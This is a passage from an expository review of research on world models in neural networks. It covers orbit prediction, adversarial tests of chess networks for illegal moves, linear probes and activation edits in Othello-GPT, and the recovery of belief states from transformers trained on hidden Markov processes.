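Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead of bins, which Vafa and colleagues had also tried and found worse. Continuous coordinates did worse because small errors grew as the network fed its own predictions back in, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size.

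Even so, the network didn't become Newtonian until they changed how much of the past it could see. They trained networks with different context lengths and probed each one for the force on the planet and for the dimensions and orientation of its elliptical orbit:

| Best linear readout (R²) | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

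With a short context, the network could do little except compute something like a force. With a long one, it apparently fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. The long-context networks also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The original transformer may therefore have had a good model of orbits, different from the one Vafa and colleagues tested for.

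This reply addresses a somewhat different question from the original one, because a linear probe can show that force is easy to read from the activations, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on force when it learns a new task. The physics was also simpler, since every sun had the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. And Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how many positions it needs, and the better predictions would lead them towards the ellipse.

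### Playing to force a mistake

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the compression test's arbitrary threshold. They set a lower standard, soundness, and search hard for violations. A network is *sound* if the move it picks is legal after every legal history. A sound network can miss any number of other legal moves, so soundness is much easier to achieve than complete recovery of the world, which earlier theory had shown to be impossible from examples alone.

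One study trained 24 networks on chess games, varying the data and the training objective. Each network then played black against opponents that made only legal moves but chose them to provoke an illegal reply. The strongest opponent looked one step ahead and picked the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal move.

None of the 24 networks was sound. In ordinary games, those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but this opponent beat a network trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time. Some failures would happen even without this opponent. A network with 99.75% legal moves and randomly scattered mistakes would make at least one illegal move in 16% of games with 70 replies.

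A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess looked much better, at least at first. Balogh and Jelasity started its matches from familiar openings and then from 60 random legal moves. The table shows how often each opponent forced an illegal move:

| How the opponent chooses its moves | Familiar openings | Random openings |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 0.39 | 0.86 |
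| Plays the network's own favourite | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Plays at random | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Plays what the network thinks least likely | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Makes a probe misread the board | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The network had seemed reliable largely because its own sensible moves kept the game in familiar positions. The fourth opponent, which uses the adversarial version of the detour test, did no better than random play. A network can evidently handle detours and still have large gaps that a more thorough search will find.

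Many of the networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't rely on an abstract board. But networks of this type learn a separate code for each position in the sequence, and the codes beyond the training length are untrained, so a network could track the board properly through move 150 and still fail after it.

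Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their transformer, about three times as large, consistently chose valid moves in situations very unlike its training data. It also adapted somewhat to a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, although programs that search ahead played the variant better. The two results are compatible, because a network can be right in nearly every strange position a researcher tries and still be wrong in positions an opponent finds by searching for its mistakes.

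### What an illegal move can mean

As with the robot vacuum that drives off the top of the stairs, an illegal chess move may come from a missing representation or from poor use of a good one, and the move alone does not show which. Balogh and Jelasity found signs of poor use with their board-reading probe. When the network trained on 10 million random games faced the opponent that tried to mislead the probe, only 14% of its illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read. In the other 86%, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out, but the network played it anyway. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports something similar for taxi rides, where the model still encoded the correct shared intersection for pairs of histories that failed the compression test.

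The orbit experiments also raise the possibility that the network has a different model that predicts just as well. An investigator can use outputs to tell two such models apart if she has both in mind and can find an input for which their predictions differ. For instance, she could simulate a planet that gets a sudden push halfway through the sequence. A network that computes forces from the last two positions should follow the new orbit almost at once, while one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions should make errors until the old orbit has dropped out of its context. But she would have to think of the ellipse first, and in a less familiar domain than planetary motion she might not know the alternative.

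## Reading the world's state from a network's activations and testing its use

An illegal move alone doesn't show whether a network lost track of the board, but an investigator who can read the network's activations can use a probe to look for a world model, in this case a representation of the board's state. She can then change the activations the probe reads and see whether the network's moves change to match. Much of what researchers know about this method comes from one small network that learned to play Othello.

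### A network that saw only moves

In Othello, each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands, and a disc can change colour many times in one game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc, and the model has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token. The training data did not include the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

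The researchers then checked how often the network's top prediction was an illegal move. The rate was 93.29% for an untrained copy, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 0.01% for the version trained on random games. To find out whether the network had simply memorised games, they retrained it without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

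### The procedure in order

1. Choose the variable. In 2022 it was the state of each square: black, white or empty.
2. Collect activations. Run the network on many games and save its residual stream after each move, together with the true board.
3. Choose a layer and a type of probe. Researchers often try every layer and start with a linear probe.
4. Fit the probe to part of the saved data.
5. Test it on data held back from the fitting.
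6. Run controls. Fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network, to the raw list of moves or to meaningless labels, and compare the scores.
7. Intervene. Change the activations until the probe reads a different board, then check whether the network's predictions are legal on that board.

For one square, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the residual stream and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible state. Softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting adjusts W to make the average *cross-entropy loss* as small as possible:

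L = −log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the probe gives to the square's true state. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. A whole board takes 64 of these probes, with 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights in all. A linear function of 512 numbers can usually match any labels at all on 512 examples, so a good fit means nothing until the probe has passed the test on new data.

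A simpler alternative is the *difference of means*. The investigator averages the activations over all positions where a square is in one state, does the same for another state, and subtracts:

d = (mean of x in the first state) − (mean of x in the second state)

To classify a new position, she checks which of the two means it lies closer to along d. This is often less accurate than a fitted probe, but d can be a better direction for editing the activations. Suppose one activation equals s + t and another equals t. Here s is 1 if a certain disc is black and 0 if it is white, and t measures how far the game has gone. A fitted probe can read s perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first. But the smallest change that raises its reading from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the first activation and subtracts 0.5 from the second, which also changes t. If s and t are unrelated in the data,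 the difference of means is (1, 0), and adding it changes only s.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tried both linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the share of squares that each kind of probe misread at its best layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
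| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board, and 20.4% is about 13. The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so the researchers concluded that the trained networks stored the board in a nonlinear form.

But a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, not the network, had worked out the board. The result with the untrained network is partial evidence against this, because that network also preserves some information about the moves, and the nonlinear probe couldn't work out the board from that information. However, training might only have arranged the moves in a way that made the board easier for the probe to work out.

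Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the doubt by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. A linear probe then read 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels. Their untrained control scored at most 37%, which is strangely low, since always guessing "empty" is right about half the time.

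The arithmetic explains why the choice of labels mattered so much. Write black as +1 and white as −1, mine as +1 and yours as −1, and the turn as +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = owner × turn

The network had stored the owner, and converting owner to colour requires multiplying two quantities that both vary, which a nonlinear probe can do but a linear one can't. Storing the owner makes sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players and the network needs to learn them only once.

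When an investigator defines a variable in a different frame from the one the network uses, a linear probe fails where a nonlinear one succeeds. The same pattern appears when the nonlinear probe computes the variable itself instead of reading it from the activations. An investigator can tell the two cases apart only by finding a coding of the variable that a linear probe can read. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a description that seems natural to a person may not be natural for the network.

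### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network used the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in its activations. They did this by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is now the probe's loss for the target board, and α sets the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed while the activations change. Nanda and colleagues could simply add a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction instead.

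Both teams scored the result the same way. For an edited board with N legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's N most probable predictions, plus the legal moves missing from those predictions.

| Edit | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board (2022) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board (2022) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
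| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction (2023) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (2023) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The count includes each illegal prediction and the legal move missed in its place, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in 17 cases. The result is most impressive for the unreachable boards, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them and the network therefore could not have been relying on similar games from its training.

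Chess networks gave similar results. Karvonen (2024) looked for the board and the players' skill in language models trained on chess games. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports that his edits also produced moves that were legal on the edited board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela represents good future moves, and that in some positions its output depends heavily on them. Finding the current board inside Leela would mean little, because Leela receives it as input.

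### Many local rules

The results of the 2022 and 2023 edits still hold, but later work has changed how researchers think the network computes the board state and its moves. A person keeps track of a game by updating the board after every move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this for 60 moves, because each update needs the result of the previous one and the network has only eight layers in which to compute them, so it has to take shortcuts.

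Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about move 30, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough to identify them.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a rule of thumb that an earlier project found in a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule fails if the discs on B4 and C4 belong to the other player and no disc of the mover's colour closes the line.

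To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing those neurons with their trees hardly affected the network's moves, but removing the neurons made the moves much worse.

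They also tested individual rules. A line of discs along a diagonal or a row, for example, can make a square a legal move. For each square, they switched off the neurons that, according to their trees, respond to one such pattern. On squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal. In control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But the move usually kept more than 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

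These findings are consistent with the earlier ones, because some local rules write the board into the early layers and others read it in layers 5 and 6 to compute which moves are legal. A board built this way may still be less reliable than one that a program updates by the rules of the game, because a local rule can be wrong in positions where no other rule corrects it.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. This probability grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate from 2022 doesn't reflect this because it was based only on the top prediction. Cao and colleagues also fed the network illegal moves and found that linear probes could distinguish them from legal ones and identify which rule a move had broken.

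A second method needed no labelled examples of illegal moves. It compared how much the activations changed from one turn to the next before and after a given move. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to about 75% when the activations were first re-encoded with a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits them into a larger set of features with only a few active at once.

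### When a good probe score means little

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect when a probe computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. The investigator gives each word in a vocabulary the same random label wherever it appears, then trains the probe to predict that label. Because the labels are random, the probe can do well only by memorising them. If it scores almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the network represents.

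An untrained network is another useful control, because a probe can be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. In an artificial world that Brodjian and colleagues call Rayworld, two discs drift across a flat area, and the network receives only a row of pixels from one side. A nonlinear probe read the discs' positions and velocities from a trained network with high accuracy, but it did almost as well on an untrained network in every version except one. In that version, discs vanish for several frames, so the network has to keep track of their positions while they are hidden.

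Sometimes the input already contains the state being read from the activations. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on four versions of Othello. In the standard game, a disc has to trap others, which then flip. For the other three, they required a disc only to touch another of its own colour, removed flipping, or did both.

| Version of the game | Probe on raw moves | Probe on trained network | Effect of edits |
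|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Easier placement, flipping | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Easier placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing each square's most common state. The last column measures how well edits along the linear probe's directions worked, from −1 (the predictions still fit the original board) to +1 (they fit the edited one). The probes scored at least 0.947 on all four trained networks, but the edits clearly worked only for the standard game.

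The last row is an extreme case. Without flipping, every standard game fills in the same checkerboard, so anyone who knows which squares have discs also knows their colours. A linear probe reads the board perfectly from both the raw moves and an untrained network. No game in the data shows what would happen if a disc had the other colour, and the network does not have to store colour separately from position.

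A network can also hold information that its later computation doesn't use, like the unused half of the activations in the formal definition of a causal model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer Othello network. But according to Brodjian and colleagues' account of that work, edits to such shallow networks had little effect.

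Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the boards they decoded from most of their 24 chess networks played no part in choosing the next move. As part of their evidence, they calculated which change in the activations would most improve the probe's reading of the board and which would most improve the network's prediction of the next move. The two directions were almost at right angles. Their average cosine was at most 0.034, about the same as the 0.036 typical of two random directions in 768 dimensions. They also found that training networks to report the board as well as the next move hardly reduced their illegal moves.

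This evidence is weaker than it looks because all of their probes read the last layer. In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found that edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward, when the network was already turning the board into legal moves. A board representation found in the last layer may be left over from earlier layers that have already used it. The chess results show that the final prediction doesn't depend much on the last layer's board representation, but not whether the network used the board earlier.

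*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) also separates the two stages in a controlled experiment, using small transformers trained on grid walks that had to end at a fixed point. Just after the first attention step, which collects information from earlier tokens, the activations held the walker's position and the time elapsed. Later computation turned these into probabilities for the next step. Recurrent networks predicted the walks just as well but had no such separate stage, so where to look for the state also depends on the type of network.

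### What an edit can and can't show

A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the changed activations as they should if the board itself had changed. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score that the network uses its representation of the board, because editing a representation that later layers don't use would not affect the output. A convincing edit changes only the predictions that should change, so Brodjian and colleagues measure the targeted change and the accuracy of the whole output separately.

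Editing a network's internal representation of the board doesn't show that the network always relies on it. In late positions, Othello-GPT often finds the legal moves before this representation is complete, yet edits by Nanda and colleagues still cut the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The representation can evidently influence the moves even when the network could have found them another way.

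An edit can also work by giving the network the output it is supposed to compute. In Rayworld, changing activations along the probes' directions didn't move the discs in the predicted picture. Brodjian and colleagues then trained an *inverse map*, a small network that takes the desired positions and produces activations to replace the real ones. This moved the discs, but when they examined the new activations, they found a rough version of the next picture. The edit therefore worked even though the network may never have stored positions.

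Some edits push activations outside their normal range. In *activation patching*, for example, a researcher replaces some activations with others, often from a different run. According to *reward-lens* (2026), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a patch can create a combination of activations that never occurs in ordinary use and trigger computations that the network would otherwise never perform. Some large effects come from these computations and aren't evidence of how the network normally works.

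To catch such cases, the library measures how unusual an edited activation a is:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose two activations normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a D of about 1.0. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives about 4.5, although each value is perfectly ordinary by itself. The library flags anything above 2 by default. That cutoff seems too low for a whole layer, because D grows with the number of dimensions. Normal activations with 512 dimensions would typically have a D of about 22.6.

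The tests on unreachable Othello boards don't rule this problem out, because an impossible board doesn't necessarily produce abnormal activations. A useful control is to change the activations by the same amount in a random direction. If that disrupts the predicted moves just as much, the original edit probably worked by damaging the network's computation. But damage alone would rarely make the network predict exactly the legal moves of the edited board, so it doesn't easily explain the Othello results.

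Failed edits can mislead too. Changing information at one layer may have no effect even if the network uses that information, particularly when several layers hold copies of it. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, because it could still read unedited activations from earlier moves. Repeating the edit at five layers in a row worked best. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and they suggest that the network may repair itself after a change. Brodjian and colleagues later succeeded with a single edit after the fourth or fifth layer.

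The direction of an edit may also be wrong. In the version with easier placement and no flipping, legal moves depend on the discs' colours, so the network must use colour somehow. Edits along the probes' directions failed, as did an inverse map fitted to all stages of the game, but an inverse map fitted to one stage succeeded, with a score of +0.86.

### Is the test circular?

One objection, raised earlier, is that this kind of test comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. To pass, a network has to behave after an edit as it should if the world had changed in the same way, and behaving correctly under such changes is much of what people mean by having a causal model. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, recover a model without edits, from the choices of an agent they assume only to be competent at its goals.

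The objection has some merit if having a world model is defined as responding correctly to edits. Under that definition, an accurate representation of the board that the network never uses doesn't count, though someone who wants to know what the network has learned may reasonably want to count it. The test also depends on the investigator, who picks the variable to edit and uses the true rules to work out which moves should follow. A network that stored the board accurately but applied the rules badly would fail the test.

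The objection is weak as a charge of circularity, though, because some networks fail the test. Brodjian and colleagues used the same architecture and methods on four versions of Othello, and edits along the probes' directions succeeded on only one.

The objection also confuses two meanings of "causal". The Othello edits show that a stored board has a causal effect on the network's predictions. They don't require the network to represent causes in the game, such as that a disc on A4 will flip the one on B4. A network could respond correctly to an edited board without being able to predict the board one move later. The test therefore assumes less than the objection suggests, but it also proves less than the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns a predictive world model rather than only a state representation. To test for a predictive model, researchers would have to change how the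 network encodes a rule, then check whether the boards it represents after later moves follow the altered rule. Cao and colleagues can read from the activations which rule a move breaks, but they leave causal tests to future work.

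## Recovering beliefs about a state that cannot be seen

A list of Othello moves determines the colour of every disc, so the probes had a definite board to recover. A robot vacuum in a dim house may get a camera picture that fits two different corners, and even a perfect predictor could only work out how likely each one is. The best the robot can keep is a belief state, as the simulated forager did for its two feeding boxes. An investigator should therefore look in the network for a probability distribution over places rather than a single location. The world model here is a state representation, although updating it also requires information about how the world changes.

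### Updating a belief one token at a time

A *hidden Markov model* is a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token with each move. One table of probabilities per token describes it completely. In the table T⁽ˣ⁾, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. An observer who knows the tables but sees only the tokens can update her belief η, a row of probabilities with one entry per state:

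η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The 1 at the end stands for a column of ones. It makes the denominator the sum of the numerator's entries, so the new belief adds up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose the observer gives each of the machine's three states a probability of 1/3 and then sees a 1. This was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The first case is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If a 0 follows, the two cases become equally likely.

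| Bits seen | 0 comes next | 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These seven rows list every belief she can hold. Together with the moves between them, they make up the *mixed-state presentation* of the process. It has more states than the machine, which has three, because predicting the machine includes working out which state it is in.

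Before the first bit, after 10 and after 01, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the three beliefs differ. The difference affects the prediction one step later. If the next bit is 0, then 10 becomes 100, which must be followed by 1, while 01 becomes 010, which must be followed by 0. A network that distinguishes these beliefs therefore represents more than its prediction of the next bit. A recurrent network must distinguish them to predict perfectly, because its internal state is its only record of earlier bits. A transformer can look back at the earlier bits, so theory doesn't guarantee that it will represent the belief at all.

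### A fractal in the residual stream

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the resulting state's most likely token with probability 0.85. After a single A, the observer assigns 85% probability to A's state, the one most likely to emit A. After A and then B, she assigns 36% to A's state, 59% to B's and 5% to C's.

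No token ever rules a state out, so the observer never becomes certain, and new histories keep producing new beliefs. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Updating on a token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, warped copy of itself near one corner. Repeated updates produce copies within copies, which form a fractal.

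The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on these tokens and recorded its final residual stream, a list of 64 numbers, for every possible input. Then they used linear regression to find a table W and a constant c that best satisfied

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the activations and b is the correct belief for the same input. When they plotted the predicted beliefs, the fractal appeared, fine detail included.

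Their controls make it hard to put this down to the regression:

- At earlier checkpoints in training, the same procedure gave a shapeless cloud that only gradually turned into the fractal.
- When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its link to the histories, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.
- When they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs, it still recovered the fractal from the other 80%, with a similar error.

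The fractal is less impressive, though, because in Mess3 the belief is nearly the same thing as the prediction. Under the process's probabilities, the chance that the next token is A is 1/3 + 0.66 × (belief in A's state − 1/3). A network that predicts the next token well must therefore output a rescaled version of the belief, so the fractal fails the condition that Li and colleagues set for an emergent model.

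### Beliefs that the next prediction does not reveal

The Random–Random–XOR process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

Here the regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one. It succeeded only when the researchers concatenated the residual streams of all the layers. They then measured the distance between every pair of beliefs the regression recovered. Distances between the true beliefs explained these distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

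The 0.31 is less informative than it looks because the regression was fitted to the true beliefs, and any accurate fit would have given a low figure for the next-token predictions. The main finding is that a linear function could separate histories that lead to the same next output. The controls used for Mess3 would make this finding more secure, because joining four layers gives the regression at least 256 numbers per input, while the process can produce at most 512 different sequences of ten bits.

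It makes sense that the final layer lacks the full belief, since it only has to produce the next token. The belief also did not have to be stored linearly anywhere in the network. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without storing it that way.

### How attention approximates the update

The update rule computes each belief from the previous one, but a transformer's attention step reads all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention step could do instead. It can start from the long-run average belief, π, and add a separate correction for each token s, as if that token were the only evidence:

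belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(state now | token s) − π]

In Mess3, if the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x, a token's correction to the belief is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step into the past. Suppose x = 0.15, which makes this factor 0.55, and each state emits its most likely token 60% of the time. After one A, the belief in the state most likely to emit A is 0.60. After four in a row, adding up the corrections gives 0.87, while the exact rule gives 0.81. The sum is too high because it ignores that the first three As had already made the state likely when it adds the correction for the fourth.

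One-layer transformers behaved much as this theory predicts. Their attention weights shrank by the expected factor, and the activations just after attention formed a fractal with the wrong shape. The rest of the layer, which processes each token separately, then corrected the shape. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. As the theory predicted, transformers with one attention head made worse predictions in these cases. Adding a second head fixed the problem.

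The same computation can be described more simply as a linear function of the recent tokens, since it is a sum with one term per token. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on another three-state process and described it this way. The transformer's output weights almost matched those of the best linear rule for a window of eight tokens. Both descriptions may be correct, since a weighted sum of recent tokens can approximate a belief fairly well.

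For some worlds, adding up the contributions of past observations gives an exact result. One example is the walks in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, where a walker's position and step count are enough to predict everything it may do next. The attention head weighted all earlier moves about equally, and opposite moves contributed opposite vectors, so the average of these vectors represented the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps.

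The researchers also ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations just after attention from position and time. The R² was 0.86 to 0.99, so the activations at that stage contain little else. In a version with obstacles, three squares have identical probabilities for the next step but different futures, and the activations still differed between them. Networks trained on different versions had very similar activations after attention and diverged only later in the network.

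This is weaker evidence of a learned model than the XOR result, because the position is the sum of the moves. A linear function could compute it from the input, as it can compute a tic-tac-toe board.

### Worlds with many parts

A belief about the whole state soon becomes too large to store. Shai and colleagues concede that, for any realistic board game, such a belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has.

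One solution is to keep a separate belief about each part of the world. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. The data did not label the parts. Each part has three hidden dimensions, so a joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The beliefs about different parts also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The result was similar in a network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief.

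Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information here because the parts are independent once the token is known. The researchers then broke this independence by sometimes replacing the token with a random one. A token that looks odd for one part is then more likely to be noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other parts too. Separate beliefs can't represent this link. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, if there was enough noise to make this worthwhile. With 20% noise, they stayed close to the separate beliefs throughout training. So an investigator may recover a set of independent parts from a network even when the parts of the world it models are not independent.

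### Different machines, same data

A network receives only tokens, and many different machines can produce the same tokens. The machine that emits 0, 1 and a random bit could toss a coin when it emits the bit. It could also toss the coin one step earlier and store the result, which would give it four hidden states. No amount of token data could distinguish the two designs. A regression to recover beliefs about the four-state machine would also succeed, because those beliefs split the probability of "random bit comes next" into two equal halves. Its success would therefore not be evidence that the network represents a stored coin toss.

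The data determine which histories have the same future. The earlier test for whether two lists of moves lead to the same state compared their legal continuations. For random processes, an investigator has to compare the probabilities of all continuations. Grouping histories whose probabilities agree gives the smallest set of states that allows the best possible prediction. The resulting model, called the *ε-machine*, is unique however the data were produced, so it is the most an investigator can hope to recover from a network trained only on prediction.

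A belief need not be a set of probabilities over a list of hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on a process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. Quantum mechanics can describe the process compactly, with a single qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) as the hidden state. The correct belief is a point on a disc, and each of the four tokens moves it in a different direction.

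Linear regression recovered the disc from transformers and recurrent networks. The angles between beliefs matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a conventional approximation based on the last three tokens. The comparison doesn't rule out every other approximation. Another process, which has no finite quantum description either but needs only three dimensions, gave a similar result. Nothing quantum happens in the hardware. Activations are continuous numbers, and a network can use them to track any small set of quantities that the future depends on, whether or not those quantities are probabilities.

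### Whether the network uses its belief

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network used the beliefs they had decoded. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the activations of the same Mess3 network so that a probe decoded a different belief, then compared the network's output with the correct prediction for that belief.

| Probe | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering |
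|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The probe that read beliefs more accurately was useless for changing them. To see why, consider the weight that a regression gives to one independent direction in the activations:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

λ is the size of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1, and another has 0.00001 for both. Ordinary regression, where λ is zero, gives the first a weight of 0.2 and the second, which hardly moves at all, a weight of 1. If λ/n is 0.001, the weights become 0.2 and 0.01. Without the penalty, a tiny nudge along the faint direction is enough to change the probe's reading, and the rest of the network barely responds.

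The network does respond to the belief if the probe finds the right directions. But Emneby and colleagues edited the activations at the last stage before the output, in a process where the belief is nearly the same as the prediction, so their success may show little more than that the output can be changed. In the XOR process, two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next bit. A stronger test would be to edit an earlier layer of the network trained on that process and check whether its predictions for later bits change as they should.

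The layer also matters in larger models. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that inserting a belief into a language model's activations at layers 18 to 25 changed its recommendations, while inserting a random vector had almost no effect. In higher layers, a probe could still read the belief, but inserting it no longer steered the answer. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the recovered states must also reproduce the transitions between states in new data, and editing each state must have a distinct effect.

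### Hidden variables in ordinary text

All of these regressions need the correct beliefs as their target. The researchers could calculate those beliefs only because they had built the process themselves and so had a full description of it, which nobody has for English.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text was never shown which direction was active, but regression still recovered the correct belief about it with an R² of 0.49. The direction rated most likely was the active one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer.

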